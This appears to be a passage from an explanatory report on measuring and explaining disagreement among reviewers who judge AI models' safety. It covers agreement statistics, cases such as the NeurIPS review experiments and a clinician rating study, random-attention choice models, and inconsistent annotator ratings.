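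Beygelzimer and colleagues found no sign that reviewing had become noisier by the 2021 conference, though it was more than five times as large and many researchers had suspected an increase. The committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23%, where random decisions would have produced 35%, which gives a kappa of 0.34. Again, a different committee would have changed about half the list of accepted papers. The 882 include 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing their reviews, and these papers count as agreements. Without them, disagreement rises to 27%.

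Percentage agreement can be very misleading when one verdict is rare. In 2021, one set of committees flagged 23 papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only 3 papers were flagged by both. The committees agreed on 96% of all 882 papers, almost always because neither had flagged the paper, and kappa is only 0.11. Safety reviewers who each restrict one model in fifty could show similarly high agreement while hardly ever restricting the same model.

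Kappa depends on how common each verdict is, so an organiser shouldn't use it to rank two panels if one judged mostly safe models and the other mostly borderline ones. It also counts a narrow difference of opinion as a full disagreement. When the NeurIPS organisers stopped counting differing decisions as disagreements if a committee had marked its own decision as one that could move up or down, disagreement fell from 23% to 16%.

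The organisers also showed committee leaders the other committee's reviews and asked why the two decisions differed. In 48% of the answers, the leaders said the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right. The answers covered only 99 of the 203 disputed papers, and people may be reluctant to abandon a decision they have already defended. Some authors had put more effort into answering one set of reviews than the other, so the committees didn't always see equally good replies.

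For 2014, Cortes and Lawrence also split the variance in reviewers' scores into 1.28 for the quality of the paper, 0.24 for the reviewer's general harshness and 1.27 for what they call subjective opinion. Harshness, or level noise, was a small part of the disagreement. They attribute the 1.27 to differences in expertise or perspective. But reviewers scored each paper only once, so that figure combines pattern noise with occasion noise, and some reviewers might have scored the same paper differently a week later.

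They calculate from these figures that the two committees' scores should correlate at about 0.50, close to the 0.55 they observed. However, 0.50 is the expected correlation between two single reviewers. The same variances imply a correlation of about 0.75 between the averages of three independent reviewers, so the committees agreed considerably less than expected. One possible explanation is that reviewers on the same committee influenced each other, which would make their three scores less informative than three independent ones.

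Cortes and Lawrence warn against treating consistency as the goal. Two committees could agree perfectly by accepting the papers with the most references. Reviewers' quality scores for the accepted papers from 2014 did not correlate significantly with citation counts seven years later.

### Krippendorff's alpha

Kappa in its basic form compares two reviewers who have both judged every case. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of reviewers, with missing ratings, and with scores as well as categories:

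α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Analysts first measure the disagreement within each pair of ratings. For categories, it is 0 if the ratings match and 1 if they don't. For scores, it is usually the square of the difference. The observed disagreement is the average over pairs of ratings of the same model, and the expected disagreement is the average over all pairs of ratings in the table, whichever models they belong to.

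The choice of disagreement measure can change alpha greatly. With squared differences, the nine averages in the three-model example have an observed disagreement of 3.33 and an expected disagreement of 8.50, so alpha is 0.61. If the analyst treats the same scores as categories, so that 8 is as far from 9 as from 3, both figures are 0.89 and alpha is 0. An alpha reported without its disagreement measure is therefore hard to interpret. Alpha also shares kappa's difficulty with rare verdicts, and because it is one number for the whole panel, it can't show whether one reviewer caused most of the disagreement.

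### The intraclass correlation and the diabetes-advice study

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the things rated. For one reviewer it is

ICC = model variance / (model variance + noise variance)

and for the average of *k* reviewers it is

ICC = model variance / (model variance + noise variance / *k*)

In the three-model example, the estimated variance between models is 3.67 and the noise variance is 2.67. The ICC is 0.58 for one reviewer on one occasion and 0.80 for the average of three.

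The ICC depends on which models are in the audit. If the three models' means were 5, 6 and 7 instead of 4, 6 and 8, and the noise stayed the same, the ICC for one reviewer would fall from 0.58 to 0.20. An organiser can therefore get a high ICC by including one obviously harmless model and one obviously dangerous one. The "consistency" version of the ICC leaves out level noise. It suits a contest in which only the ranking matters, but a safety verdict usually depends on a fixed threshold, so the "absolute agreement" version suits an audit better.

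Guo, Lai and colleagues (2026) used absolute agreement in *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses*, a study of diabetes advice. Six senior UK clinicians and a chatbot built on GPT-5.1 answered the same patients' questions about glucose monitor readings. Three of the clinicians then rated each of the 288 answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, without knowing who had written it and never rating their own. The overall score was the average across the six qualities.

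For that overall score, the ICC was 0.27 for one clinician and 0.53 for the average of three. The single-clinician ICC was 0.32 for empathy and for how usable the advice was, but only 0.09 for clinical accuracy, which one might expect experts to agree about most. Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that about a quarter of a performance rating reflects the employee's actual performance, which is similar to the 0.27 for the overall score.

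The clinicians' scores for accuracy may have been close together despite the low figure. They gave most answers 4 or 5, so there was little real variation between answers, and even small disagreements between clinicians could obscure it. A table of the gaps between their scores would show whether that was the case.

The chatbot's answers averaged 4.37 and the clinicians' 3.58, and much of the agreement in the overall ICC reflected this difference. Within the chatbot's answers alone, the ICC for one rater was 0.15, and within the clinicians' it was 0.05. A panel can likewise agree that one company's models are safer than another's yet be almost useless for choosing between two models from the same company. Anyone reporting an ICC should calculate it within the group that people have to choose from.

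### Fitting a statistical model when some graders are AI systems

Having every reviewer rate every item is often impractical. Some panels combine human graders with AI ones. *LLM judges on trial*, from the UK AI Security Institute, mentions findings that AI graders favour longer answers and answers from models in their own family. Its proposed framework estimates these effects alongside an evaluation's main result.

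The framework uses generalised linear models, which predict a grade from a weighted sum of factors. A simple version for a safety review might be

predicted score = baseline + effect of the model + effect of an AI grader + extra effect when the grader and the model share a developer

The third term measures whether AI graders are generally harsher or more lenient than people, which is a form of level noise. The fourth would measure whether they favour related models, which is a form of pattern noise. The method can be adapted to pass-or-fail verdicts, ordered scales and counts of mistakes. Because it is Bayesian, it gives each estimate as a range of plausible values with probabilities. With three reviewers, the range for level noise would be very wide, so readers could see how little the audit had established.

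The method can't separate effects that always occurred together. If an AI grader graded only its own developer's models, no calculation can separate favouritism from general leniency. So the organiser has to assign some of each developer's models to each type of grader before the audit begins.

### How many reviewers and files

Ewen and colleagues, following earlier advice on expert panels, consider seven experts the minimum. This roughly fits statistical theory. If reviewers' harshness follows a bell curve and the audit measures each person's average well, then with three reviewers the true level noise could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the measured figure. The range narrows to about 0.6 to 2.2 times with seven reviewers, and to about 0.8 to 1.5 times with twenty.

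Adding reviewers also makes the panel's average more reliable. If one clinician's overall rating in the diabetes study has an ICC of 0.27, the formula above implies that the average rating from eleven similar clinicians would have an ICC of 0.80. Reaching 0.80 for clinical accuracy would take 42 clinicians. When a panel needs that many, improving the instructions is likely to be cheaper than adding clinicians.

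Adding files can't make up for having too few reviewers, because one person's ratings are not independent of each other. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured the effect of ignoring this. In one of their datasets, 123 people had all rated the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. The researchers simulated two AI systems, one that matched the human ratings and one with 30% of its responses randomly altered, and calculated how many ratings were needed to tell them apart.

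A difference between systems usually counts as statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05, which means that a difference this large would appear less than 5% of the time if the systems were equally good. With 5,000 ratings and majority voting, the p-value was 0.019 when the simulation drew new raters for every conversation, which made the evidence look stronger than it was. The p-value rose to 0.045 when the simulation kept each rater's judgements together.

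Pandita and colleagues also compared ways of dividing up a fixed number of ratings. For a measure based on the whole spread of ratings, 1,000 ratings worked best as 100 people judging each of ten conversations. With the method that ignored raters' habits, the best division came out as 40 people judging each of 25 conversations. On another dataset, of social media comments, majority voting worked best with a single rating per comment, so the best division depends on the purpose. The raters were members of the public giving quick judgements, and the exact numbers won't carry over to experts reading long files. Experts' scores will still depend on who gives them, though, and if seven reviewers each score twelve files, the 84 scores reflect the habits of only seven people.

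The organiser needs enough files near the decision threshold, since verdicts change on those files. The 2014 NeurIPS experiment had 166 papers, but the share of accepted papers that a second committee would also accept was calculated from only about 43. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that the true share could be between 38% and just over 60%. An audit can deliberately include more borderline models, as long as the organiser doesn't present its disagreement rate as typical of all reviews.

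A reasonable first audit might have seven reviewers each rate twelve files, about half of them borderline, and then rate three of those files again in disguised form. That makes 105 ratings, including 21 repeated pairs. Provided the reviewers didn't recognise the repeated files, the true occasion noise would lie within roughly 0.8 to 1.4 times the measured value. If each rating takes two hours, each reviewer needs thirty hours. An organiser who can't get that much time should shorten the files before cutting the number of reviewers.

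## How random attention to attributes produces different verdicts

A noise audit can show that a reviewer scored the same file 4 in March and 6 in June, but it can't explain the change. The reviewer may have considered different things each time. A holistic judgement requires keeping coding ability, biological misuse, deceptive behaviour and much else in mind at once, and the reviewer may have forgotten the cyber results in March.

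Under random attention, a reviewer considers each attribute only with some probability on a given occasion. Reviewers can then disagree even if they have the same evidence and the same priorities. A small model shows how much disagreement this could cause on its own.

### Adding up the attributes a reviewer notices

Each attribute *i* has a value *v*ᵢ, which is positive for a benefit and negative for a risk. The reviewer notices attribute *i* with probability *a*ᵢ and adds up the values of the attributes they noticed. They say "release" if the sum is positive and "restrict" if it is negative. If the sum is zero, they give no verdict.

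Under the model's assumptions, noticing one attribute doesn't change the reviewer's chance of noticing another, and an attribute they overlook counts as zero, as if the AI model lacked that benefit or risk.

Biological misuse, for example, has a value of −3 in Model Q, the invented model with six attributes. If reviewers notice it with probability 0.7, it contributes −3 to 70% of reviews and 0 to the other 30%, an average of −2.1. Its variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average, which is 0.7 × 9 − 2.1², or 1.89. In symbols this is *av*² − *a*²*v*², which simplifies to *a*(1 − *a*)*v*². Because reviewers notice each attribute independently, the variances add up:

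variance of the sum = Σ *a*ᵢ(1 − *a*ᵢ)*v*ᵢ²

The squares of Model Q's six values add up to 31. If *a* is 0.7 for every attribute, the variance of the sum is 0.7 × 0.3 × 31, or 6.51, and the standard deviation is 2.55. The average sum is −0.7, so the standard deviation is more than three times the distance from the average to the cutoff between the two verdicts.

To get the exact chance of each verdict, we can list all 64 combinations of noticed and overlooked attributes. A reviewer notices all six in only 12% of reviews, and then says "restrict". They overlook deceptive behaviour and nothing else in another 5%, and then say "release". Adding up all 64 gives these results:

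| Model Q | *a* = 0.7 | *a* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| "Release" | 34.6% | 12.5% |
| "Restrict" | 56.7% | 86.9% |
| Tied | 8.7% | 0.6% |
| Two reviews match | 44.9% | 77.0% |
| Standard deviation of the sum | 2.55 | 1.21 |

Two reviews match if both end in "release", both end in "restrict" or both end in a tie. For a reviewer with a 0.7 chance of noticing each attribute, the chance of a match is 0.346² + 0.567² + 0.087², or 44.9%, so they would agree with their own earlier verdict less than half the time. If the organiser counted every tie as "restrict", the match rates would rise to 54.7% and 78.1%.

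The reviewers in the model are identical, so all of this disagreement is occasion noise. But an organiser with only one verdict from each reviewer might easily conclude that they held different opinions about Model Q.

### Why large benefits and large risks divide reviewers

Benefits and risks offset each other in the sum, but both add to the variance because squares are always positive. The next table compares Model Q with two other invented models, again with every *a* at 0.7. Model S is as useful as Model Q but has only one small risk, and Model W has little benefit or risk. The last column gives the chance that one of two reviews ends in "release" and the other in "restrict".

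| | Benefits | Risks | Full sum | "Release" | "Restrict" | Tied | Opposite verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Q | +3, +2, +1 | −3, −2, −2 | −1 | 34.6% | 56.7% | 8.7% | 39.3% |
| Model S | +3, +2, +1 | −1, 0, 0 | +5 | 92.9% | 1.9% | 5.2% | 3.5% |
| Model W | +1, 0, 0 | −1, −1, 0 | −1 | 6.3% | 61.6% | 32.1% | 7.8% |

Reviewers of Model S say "restrict" only if they notice its one risk and overlook all three benefits. Models W and Q have the same full sum, but reviewers of Model W say "release" only if they notice its one benefit and overlook both risks, while overlooking any one risk is enough for reviewers of Model Q to say "release".

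The size of the scores matters only relative to the margin between benefits and risks. Doubling every score for Model Q would double both the sum and the standard deviation, so reviewers would give the same verdicts as before. Reviewers disagree most about models whose large benefits and large risks almost cancel. This may often be true of the most capable models, since an ability such as finding software flaws is both useful and dangerous.

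### What a prompt to consider every attribute should do

If reviewers disagree because they overlook things, a prompt that lists every attribute should help by raising *a*, the chance that a reviewer notices a given attribute. Raising *a* from 0.7 to 0.95 cuts *a*(1 − *a*) by more than three quarters and increases the share of reviewers who reach the verdict of the full sum from 56.7% to 86.9%. Reviewers who noticed everything would always agree. But even at 0.95, a reviewer misses at least one of the six attributes in 26% of reviews, and Model Q's margin is so thin that one miss can change the verdict.

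The standard deviation is a poor guide to progress here because it depends on *a*(1 − *a*), which is largest when *a* is 0.5. It is the same whether a reviewer notices attributes 30% or 70% of the time, but two reviews match in 36.1% of cases at 30% and 44.9% at 70%.

The prompt also has to list both benefits and risks. Suppose it lists only the risks, so that reviewers notice risks with probability 0.95 and benefits with probability 0.7. Two verdicts on Model Q then match 85.1% of the time, compared with 77.0% for a complete prompt. But the improvement comes from tilting everyone towards "restrict". For example, if a model has benefits of +3, +2 and +2 and risks of −3, −2 and −1, a reviewer who counted everything would get +1 and say "release". With the risks-only prompt, reviewers say "restrict" about 60% of the time and "release" 38% of the time. An organisation may well want to lean towards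 caution, but it can do that openly by requiring a higher sum for release.

These figures assume that a prompt really does raise attention from 0.7 to 0.95, which only an experiment with reviewers could establish.

### When the two assumptions fail

Attention to different attributes may not be independent. Suppose the file has one chapter on benefits and one on risks, and a reviewer takes in either all of a chapter, with probability 0.7, or none of it. They take in both chapters 49% of the time and say "restrict". They take in only the benefits 21% of the time, only the risks 21% of the time, and neither 9% of the time. The standard deviation of the scores rises from 2.55 to 4.22, because the extreme sums of +6 and −7 now each occur in 21% of reviews instead of about 1%. An organiser who looked only at scores would think that the reviewers had become less consistent, but the chance of matching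 verdicts rises from 44.9% to 54.2%.

Linked attention can also reduce the variance. If a single test result counts as +2 for usefulness and −2 for risk, a reviewer who forgets the result leaves out both scores, and the sum stays the same.

The other assumption, that an overlooked attribute counts as zero, probably underestimates experienced reviewers. Someone who has forgotten the cyber results may assume they were about average. If the reviewer fills each gap with an assumed value *d*ᵢ, only the difference between the true and assumed values creates noise, and the variance becomes Σ *a*ᵢ(1 − *a*ᵢ)(*v*ᵢ − *d*ᵢ)². With assumed values of +2 for every benefit and −2 for every risk, Model Q's standard deviation falls to 0.79 and its percentages become the same as Model W's. Opposite verdicts drop from 39.3% to 7.8%, though almost a third of reviews end in a tie. Assuming average values works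 badly for unusual models, because a reviewer who assumes an average biological risk will miss an exceptional one.

Reviewers may also be better at noticing important attributes than minor ones. If they always notice coding and biological misuse, the two largest attributes, and notice each of the others with probability 0.7, the standard deviation is 1.65. Reviewers reach the same verdict whether they add up the values they noticed or average them, because the sum and the average always have the same sign.

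### Choosing by one attribute at a time

The idea that people choose inconsistently because their attention shifts is much older than AI safety reviews. *A Random Attention Model* (Cattaneo, Ma and colleagues, 2020) credits Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) with the first report that an individual's choices often vary at random. *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization* (Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer, 2014) cites an experiment in which 11 of 12 people did not repeat their choice when shown the same options again.

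In *Elimination by aspects* (1972), Tversky proposed a process that could produce such choices. An aspect is a feature that an option either has or lacks. The chooser draws one aspect at random, with more important aspects more likely to be drawn, and discards every option that lacks it. They repeat this until one option is left.

Suppose an organisation is choosing between two AI models. Model F is strong at coding, which has an importance of 3, and Model G has low biological risk, which has an importance of 2. Both are reliable, so drawing reliability eliminates neither, and the chooser draws again. The chooser therefore picks Model F 3 times out of 5. For two options, this calculation uses the same formula that Frank Restle published in the early 1960s, which the lecture slides *Heuristic Choice Models* present alongside Tversky's work.

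Unlike the reviewer in the adding-up model, Tversky's chooser never weighs coding against biological risk. If only one option has the first aspect that comes up, the chooser picks that option. Kohli and Jedidi (2015) derive the same rule by assuming that the value of each aspect varies randomly, so choices that fit the rule don't prove that attention was shifting.

Gul and colleagues proposed a related model called the attribute rule. The chooser draws an attribute with probability proportional to its value, then picks among the options that have it, favouring those that have it most strongly. Their example, adapted from the economist Gérard Debreu, is a traveller who can take a bus or a train. If the value of bus travel is 3 and the value of train travel is 2, the traveller takes the bus 60% of the time. If there are three buses in different colours, the traveller takes each bus 20% of the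 time and still takes the train 40% of the time. An older rule by R. Duncan Luce gives each option its own value, so with three buses at 3 and a train at 2, the train's share would fall to 18%.

The attribute rule and Tversky's rule give different results when one option has everything another has and more. In a second example, one airline flies to two destinations that the traveller likes equally, and a rival flies only to the first. Under the attribute rule, the traveller draws the first destination half the time and then chooses either airline with equal probability, so the bigger airline gets 75% of the choices. Under Tversky's rule, if the destinations are the only aspects, the traveller keeps drawing until the second destination comes up, and so always picks the bigger airline.

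Gul and colleagues also insist that attributes are subjective and that an observer has to infer them from choices. In a safety review, the reviewer may not use the same six attributes that the organiser listed. Someone who treats ten coding benchmarks as one attribute will notice or overlook them together, while a colleague who treats them as ten attributes may notice four and overlook the rest.

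### Overlooking whole options

People can also overlook an entire option, not just one of its attributes, as when a hurried doctor never thinks of the right disease. *Attention-Entropy Random Utility* (Ghaderi, 2026) suggests that theories about overlooked options suit choices between many simple things, while its own theory, about overlooked attributes, suits choices between complex ones. A safety review usually covers one model or a few complicated ones, so reviewers are more likely to overlook attributes. The theories about overlooked options are still useful because they explain what an observer can learn from inconsistent choices.

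*Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2012) assumes that a person considers each option with a fixed, independent probability and picks the best of those they considered. If they considered none, they choose nothing. The chance of choosing an option is therefore the chance of considering it multiplied by the chance of overlooking every better option.

Suppose an organisation prefers Model F to Model G, but considers F only 30% of the time and G 90% of the time. It picks F whenever it considers F, so in 30% of cases. It picks G only when it considers G but not F, which happens in 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%, of cases. An observer can't infer its preference from these totals, because it picks the model it likes less about twice as often. Removing an option gives the observer more information. Without G, F's share stays at 30%, but without F, G's share rises from 63% to 90%.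 Manzini and Mariotti prove that an observer can use such comparisons to work out both the chooser's ranking and the probability of considering each option.

The result depends on the attention probabilities staying the same whatever other options are available. Manzini and Mariotti cite a study of product brands to support this assumption. But they prove that if attention can vary with the available options in any way, the theory fits every possible set of choices and so can't be tested.

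Cattaneo and colleagues propose a weaker condition that is still testable, called monotonic attention. For any set of options a person might consider, removing an option outside that set must not make the person less likely to consider exactly that set. In symbols, μ(*T*|*S*) ≤ μ(*T*|*S* − *a*), where μ(*T*|*S*) is the probability of considering exactly the set *T* when the options in *S* are available, and *a* is an available option outside *T*. Both Manzini and Mariotti's rule and a version of elimination by aspects meet the condition.

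It provides a test of preference. If people choose A less often after B is removed, they must prefer A to B. Removing B cannot reduce how often they choose A without considering B, so the drop must come from times when they considered both and chose A.

The monotonic test often reveals only part of a person's preferences, but stronger assumptions can give the wrong answer. In one of Cattaneo and colleagues' examples, an online shopper likes product C best, then A, then B, but the products she sees depend on her search engine and device. Her choices fit a popular theory of attention exactly, and an analyst who believed that theory would conclude that she liked C least. The monotonic test shows that she prefers A to B, because she chooses A 50% of the time when B is available and only 15% when it isn't, but it doesn't show where C ranks.

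The adding-up model meets a similar condition for attributes. If reviewers notice each of Model Q's six attributes with probability 0.7, they miss only cyber misuse in 5% of reviews. If the organiser deletes the cyber results from the file, they notice all five remaining attributes in 17%. Real reviewers could break the condition, for example if seeing the cyber results makes them think of biological misuse. Even when the condition holds, Cattaneo and colleagues' test of preference does not apply here, because reviewers add up attributes rather than picking the best one.

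### Two rules for attention to attributes

*Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik, 2026) applies independent probabilities to attributes instead of options. It proposes two rules, both of which let a person defer by choosing nothing.

The paper's main example has two attributes and three options, which could be AI models X, Y and Z. A reviewer notices the first attribute with probability 0.6 and ranks the models on it in the order X, Y, Z. They notice the second with probability 0.9 and rank the models on it in the order Y, X, Z.

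Under the multiplicative rule, the model that ranks first on an attribute gets the probability that the person notices that attribute, and the other two models split the remainder equally. The first attribute gives X 0.6 and the others 0.2 each, and the second gives Y 0.9 and the others 0.05 each. Multiplying each model's numbers across the attributes gives its chance of being the person's choice.

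The additive rule gives a model three points for ranking first on an attribute, two for second and one for third. It multiplies each score by the probability of noticing that attribute, adds the results and divides by 12, the total points across both attributes.

| | Multiplicative rule | Additive rule |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 | (0.6 × 3 + 0.9 × 2) / 12 = 0.30 |
| Model Y | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | (0.6 × 2 + 0.9 × 3) / 12 = 0.325 |
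| Model Z | 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 | (0.6 × 1 + 0.9 × 1) / 12 = 0.125 |
| Deferral | 0.78 | 0.25 |

Deferral is so common under the multiplicative rule because X and Y each rank first on only one attribute. The rule also makes people defer more as the number of attributes grows. If people notice each of ten attributes with probability 0.9, they would choose an option that ranks first on all ten only 35% of the time. Basu Mallik and colleagues attribute this increase in deferral to the mental effort of considering so many attributes. People sometimes put off a decision when each option is better in a different way. Ghaderi cites an experiment in which more people chose nothing after the researchers added a better music player to a cheap, popular one. But the probabilities in the table come from invented inputs, so they don't show how often real people defer.

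The additive rule can also reproduce the attraction effect, in which adding an inferior option changes which of the others people prefer. Suppose the two attention probabilities are 0.4 and 0.5, and model X is ahead on the first attribute while model Y is ahead on the second. People choose Y 23.3% of the time and X 21.7%. Adding a third model that is worse than X on both attributes but better than Y on the first reverses the order, so that people choose X 18.3% of the time and Y 15.8%. If safety reviewers behave like this, adding an obviously weak model for comparison could change which of the two serious candidates they favour.

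Both rules assume that a person's attention to one attribute is independent of their attention to another. Basu Mallik and colleagues suggest relaxing this assumption in future work, and Ghaderi's theory already does. It proposes that people favour sets of attributes that make one option stand out, because a clear-cut choice leaves them feeling more confident. A reviewer of Model Q who behaved this way would tend to concentrate on either the benefits or the risks, since a mixture gives no clear answer. Ghaderi used computational experiments to test how well the theory predicts choices, so applying it to safety reviewers is a guess.

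### From choosing between models to rating one

These theories describe choices between options, but a reviewer of Model Q has only one model to judge. To apply the theories, we treat "release" and "restrict" as the options. The three benefits favour "release" and the three risks favour "restrict". For the rules that draw one attribute at a time, an attribute's importance is the size of its score. For the other rules, the reviewer notices each attribute with probability 0.7.

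| Rule applied to Model Q | "Release" | "Restrict" | No verdict | If the reviewer notices everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up noticed attributes | 34.6% | 56.7% | 8.7% | Always "restrict" |
| Tversky's rule or the attribute rule | 46.2% | 53.8% | 0% | Not applicable, as one attribute decides |
| Multiplicative rule | 0.9% | 0.9% | 98.1% | Never a verdict |
| Additive rule | 35.0% | 35.0% | 30.0% | "Release" and "restrict" equally often |

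The multiplicative rule works badly here because it comes close to letting any single attribute block a verdict. Basu Mallik and colleagues compare it to a family that buys a house only if every member likes it best. A model with any serious benefit and any serious risk would almost never get a verdict. The problem with the additive rule is that it uses only rankings, so three benefits worth 6 points exactly balance three risks worth 7.

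The last column matters to anyone considering a checklist for reviewers. If reviewers add up what they notice, a complete checklist should bring them together on "restrict". If they follow the multiplicative rule, it should bring them together on no verdict at all. If they follow the additive rule, their verdicts will still vary however carefully they read. The case for a checklist therefore assumes that reviewers weigh attributes against each other and that the randomness lies in what they notice, which seems reasonable for people who have to give an overall judgement.

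None of these works tests its theory on AI safety reviewers. The closest evidence comes from studies of doctors, cited by Basu Mallik and colleagues, in which the order of a patient's symptoms affected the diagnosis. These studies suggest that the way a file presents its evidence can sway experts too. But an order effect may not cause noise. If all the reviewers read the same system card from front to back, they may all underrate whatever is in the last chapter and agree on the wrong verdict.

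### What verdicts can reveal about attention

In principle, an observer can work out a person's attention from their choices. Basu Mallik and colleagues prove that two simple kinds of observation are enough for both of their rules. When only one attribute is relevant, how often a person accepts a single option gives the probability that they notice that attribute, and their choices between pairs of options give the rankings. The attribute rule needs much richer data. Gul and colleagues can recover its values uniquely only if several conditions hold. One condition is that every attribute has several options with that attribute and no other, which real AI models can't satisfy because they all have more than one attribute.

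The organiser learns far less from repeated verdicts on a single full file. However many times reviewers judge Model Q, the organiser sees only how often they say "release", say "restrict" or give no verdict. The adding-up model has twelve unknowns for that file, a value and an attention probability for each of the six attributes, and many combinations of values and probabilities would produce the same percentages.

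Changing what is in the file narrows the possibilities. Suppose a file contains only coding, at +3, and cyber misuse, at −2, and the reviewer notices each with probability 0.7. Reviewers who notice coding (70%) say "release", whether or not they also notice cyber misuse. Those who notice only cyber misuse (21%) say "restrict", and the remaining 9% notice neither. This is Manzini and Mariotti's formula with attributes in place of options, and the organiser can use it to work out which attribute counts for more and how often reviewers notice each one.

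Reviewers are probably more likely to notice the cyber results on a page with two items than in a long system card. Manzini and Mariotti's formula and the two 2026 rules assume that the number of other items makes no difference, while Ghaderi's theory allows attention to depend on what else the choice includes. An organiser who estimates attention from short files will probably underestimate how much reviewers overlook in a full review.

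## Telling random attention from other causes of disagreement

Random attention alone can split a panel's verdicts on Model Q, but perfectly attentive reviewers with different priorities could produce the same split. An organiser who sees such a split in real verdicts therefore can't conclude that random attention caused it. The cause matters because a list of attributes helps reviewers who forget some of them, but not reviewers who remember them all and disagree about which matter most.

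### Six rival causes

Some reviewers give the attributes different weights. Suppose one reviewer values usefulness 25% more than the scores for Model Q reflect. The benefits then add up to 7.5 instead of 6, the risks still add up to 7, and the sum is 7.5 − 7 = +0.5. If this reviewer considers the whole file, they always say "release", and reminders won't change that because they haven't forgotten anything.

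A reminder can make such a panel disagree more. If this reviewer and a colleague with ordinary weights each notice any given attribute with probability 0.7, they give opposite verdicts on Model Q 45% of the time. If a reminder makes both notice everything, they always give opposite verdicts, although each reviewer is now consistent.

Reviewers may also disagree because they interpret an attribute differently. One may take "deceptive behaviour" to mean lying to users, while another also includes behaving better when tested. The same problem arose with "drop-in replacement" in Anthropic's staff survey, and it can arise when psychiatrists with different clinical frameworks assess one patient's symptoms. Reviewers who interpret the attribute the same way may still use the scale differently, so two people who both consider a risk moderate may score it 4 and 6. Some reviewers may also have information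 that others lack, as METR did when it read non-public documents.

A reviewer may also have no settled opinion. Someone who has never thought about how to rate the risk of AI self-improvement will still write down a number if the form requires one, and may write a different number a month later.

Finally, a general liking or dislike of a model can affect the scores for both risk and usefulness. Suppose a reviewer's liking for Model Q moves each of its six scores up by half a point. The benefits rise to 7.5, the risks shrink to 5.5, and the sum goes from −1 to +2. An equally strong dislike takes it to −4. The sum moves by three points in each case because all six small shifts go in the same direction.

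### What each cause predicts

The organiser can look for four kinds of evidence. The table assumes that one cause operates alone.

| Cause | Same reviewer judges the file again | Scores for each attribute | After a reminder of every attribute | In an interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random attention | Verdict often changes | Similar across reviewers | Verdicts converge | "I forgot the cyber results" |
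| Different weights | Verdict stays the same | Similar across reviewers | No change | Reviewer defends their priorities |
| Different readings | Verdict stays the same | Differ on the ambiguous attributes | No change | Reviewers define the attribute differently |
| Different use of the scale | Verdict stays the same | One reviewer is higher throughout, but the order matches | No change | Reviewers explain a score of 7 differently |
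| Different information | Verdict stays the same until the reviewer learns more | Differ where the evidence differs | No change, unless it supplies missing evidence | Reviewers cite different evidence |
| No settled opinion | Verdict often changes | Change from one occasion to the next | Verdicts stay erratic | Vague or shifting reasons |
| General liking or dislike | Verdict stays the same while the feeling lasts | High usefulness goes with low risk, and the reverse | Little change | An overall impression, with reasons added later |

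Random attention and the lack of a settled opinion can both make reviewers contradict themselves. To tell them apart, the organiser can ask reviewers to score each attribute twice, some weeks apart. A question about cyber misuse directs the reviewer's attention to it, so if random attention caused the contradiction, the two scores should be close. If the reviewer has no settled opinion about cyber misuse, the scores will vary as much as the verdict did.

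The reminder separates random attention from other causes less cleanly than the table suggests. If the list includes cyber misuse, a reviewer may infer that the organiser thinks it important and give it more weight. Some verdicts will also change because people read the file again. To account for rereading, the organiser can ask half the reviewers to reread the file without a list, and see whether verdicts converge more among those who got one.

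Interviews are the weakest evidence of why reviewers disagree. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) cites research in which people confidently explained choices they had not made. A reviewer whose verdict changed at random may still give a plausible reason for the change.

### Ratings without a settled opinion

Companies train chatbots partly on ratings from annotators, people who score the chatbots' responses. In the ICML conference paper *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many of these ratings don't express a real preference. They studied PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbot responses, and PluriHarms, in which people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were.

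PRISM contains 44 cases in which a person rated the same response to the same prompt twice, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases into four types.

| Response type | Source of the rating | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no opinion but has to answer | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello" got 10, 50 and 100 |
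| Constructed preference | The person forms an opinion on the spot from whatever comes to mind | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | The person misread the response or the task | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt got 47 and 1 |
| Genuine preference | The person has a real opinion, here one that is still forming | 1 | Agreement with a political statement got 63 and 85 |

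Safety and helpfulness often conflict when a chatbot avoids a sensitive subject. In one conversation about slavery and racism, the chatbot suggested changing the topic, and the same person rated this reply 90 on one occasion and 59 on another. The reply could be a sensible way to avoid harm or a refusal to discuss something important. Ghafouri and colleagues class such differences as constructed preferences and think the person probably had a different consideration in mind each time.

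This explanation is very close to random attention. But the 14 cases also include other conflicts, such as a request for a story that got advice about a cookbook, and the paper doesn't count conflicts between safety and helpfulness separately. The researchers also used the presence of conflicting criteria to decide which cases were constructed preferences, so the link between the two partly results from how they classified the cases. They acknowledge that they can't observe what people were thinking, and that the 44 cases can't show how common each type is among ratings in general.

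The paper reports that inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks, which is good evidence against carelessness as the explanation. It doesn't rule out random attention, because a conscientious reviewer can pass every check and still not think of the cyber results while forming a verdict.

PluriHarms compared people's ratings of pairs of requests that meant the same thing but were worded differently. The two ratings were more than 30 points apart in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 and 0 to two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. The wording also affected the group's average ratings, which were 79.6 and 64.7 for those two requests. An organiser who measured only how much people varied would miss that shared shift.

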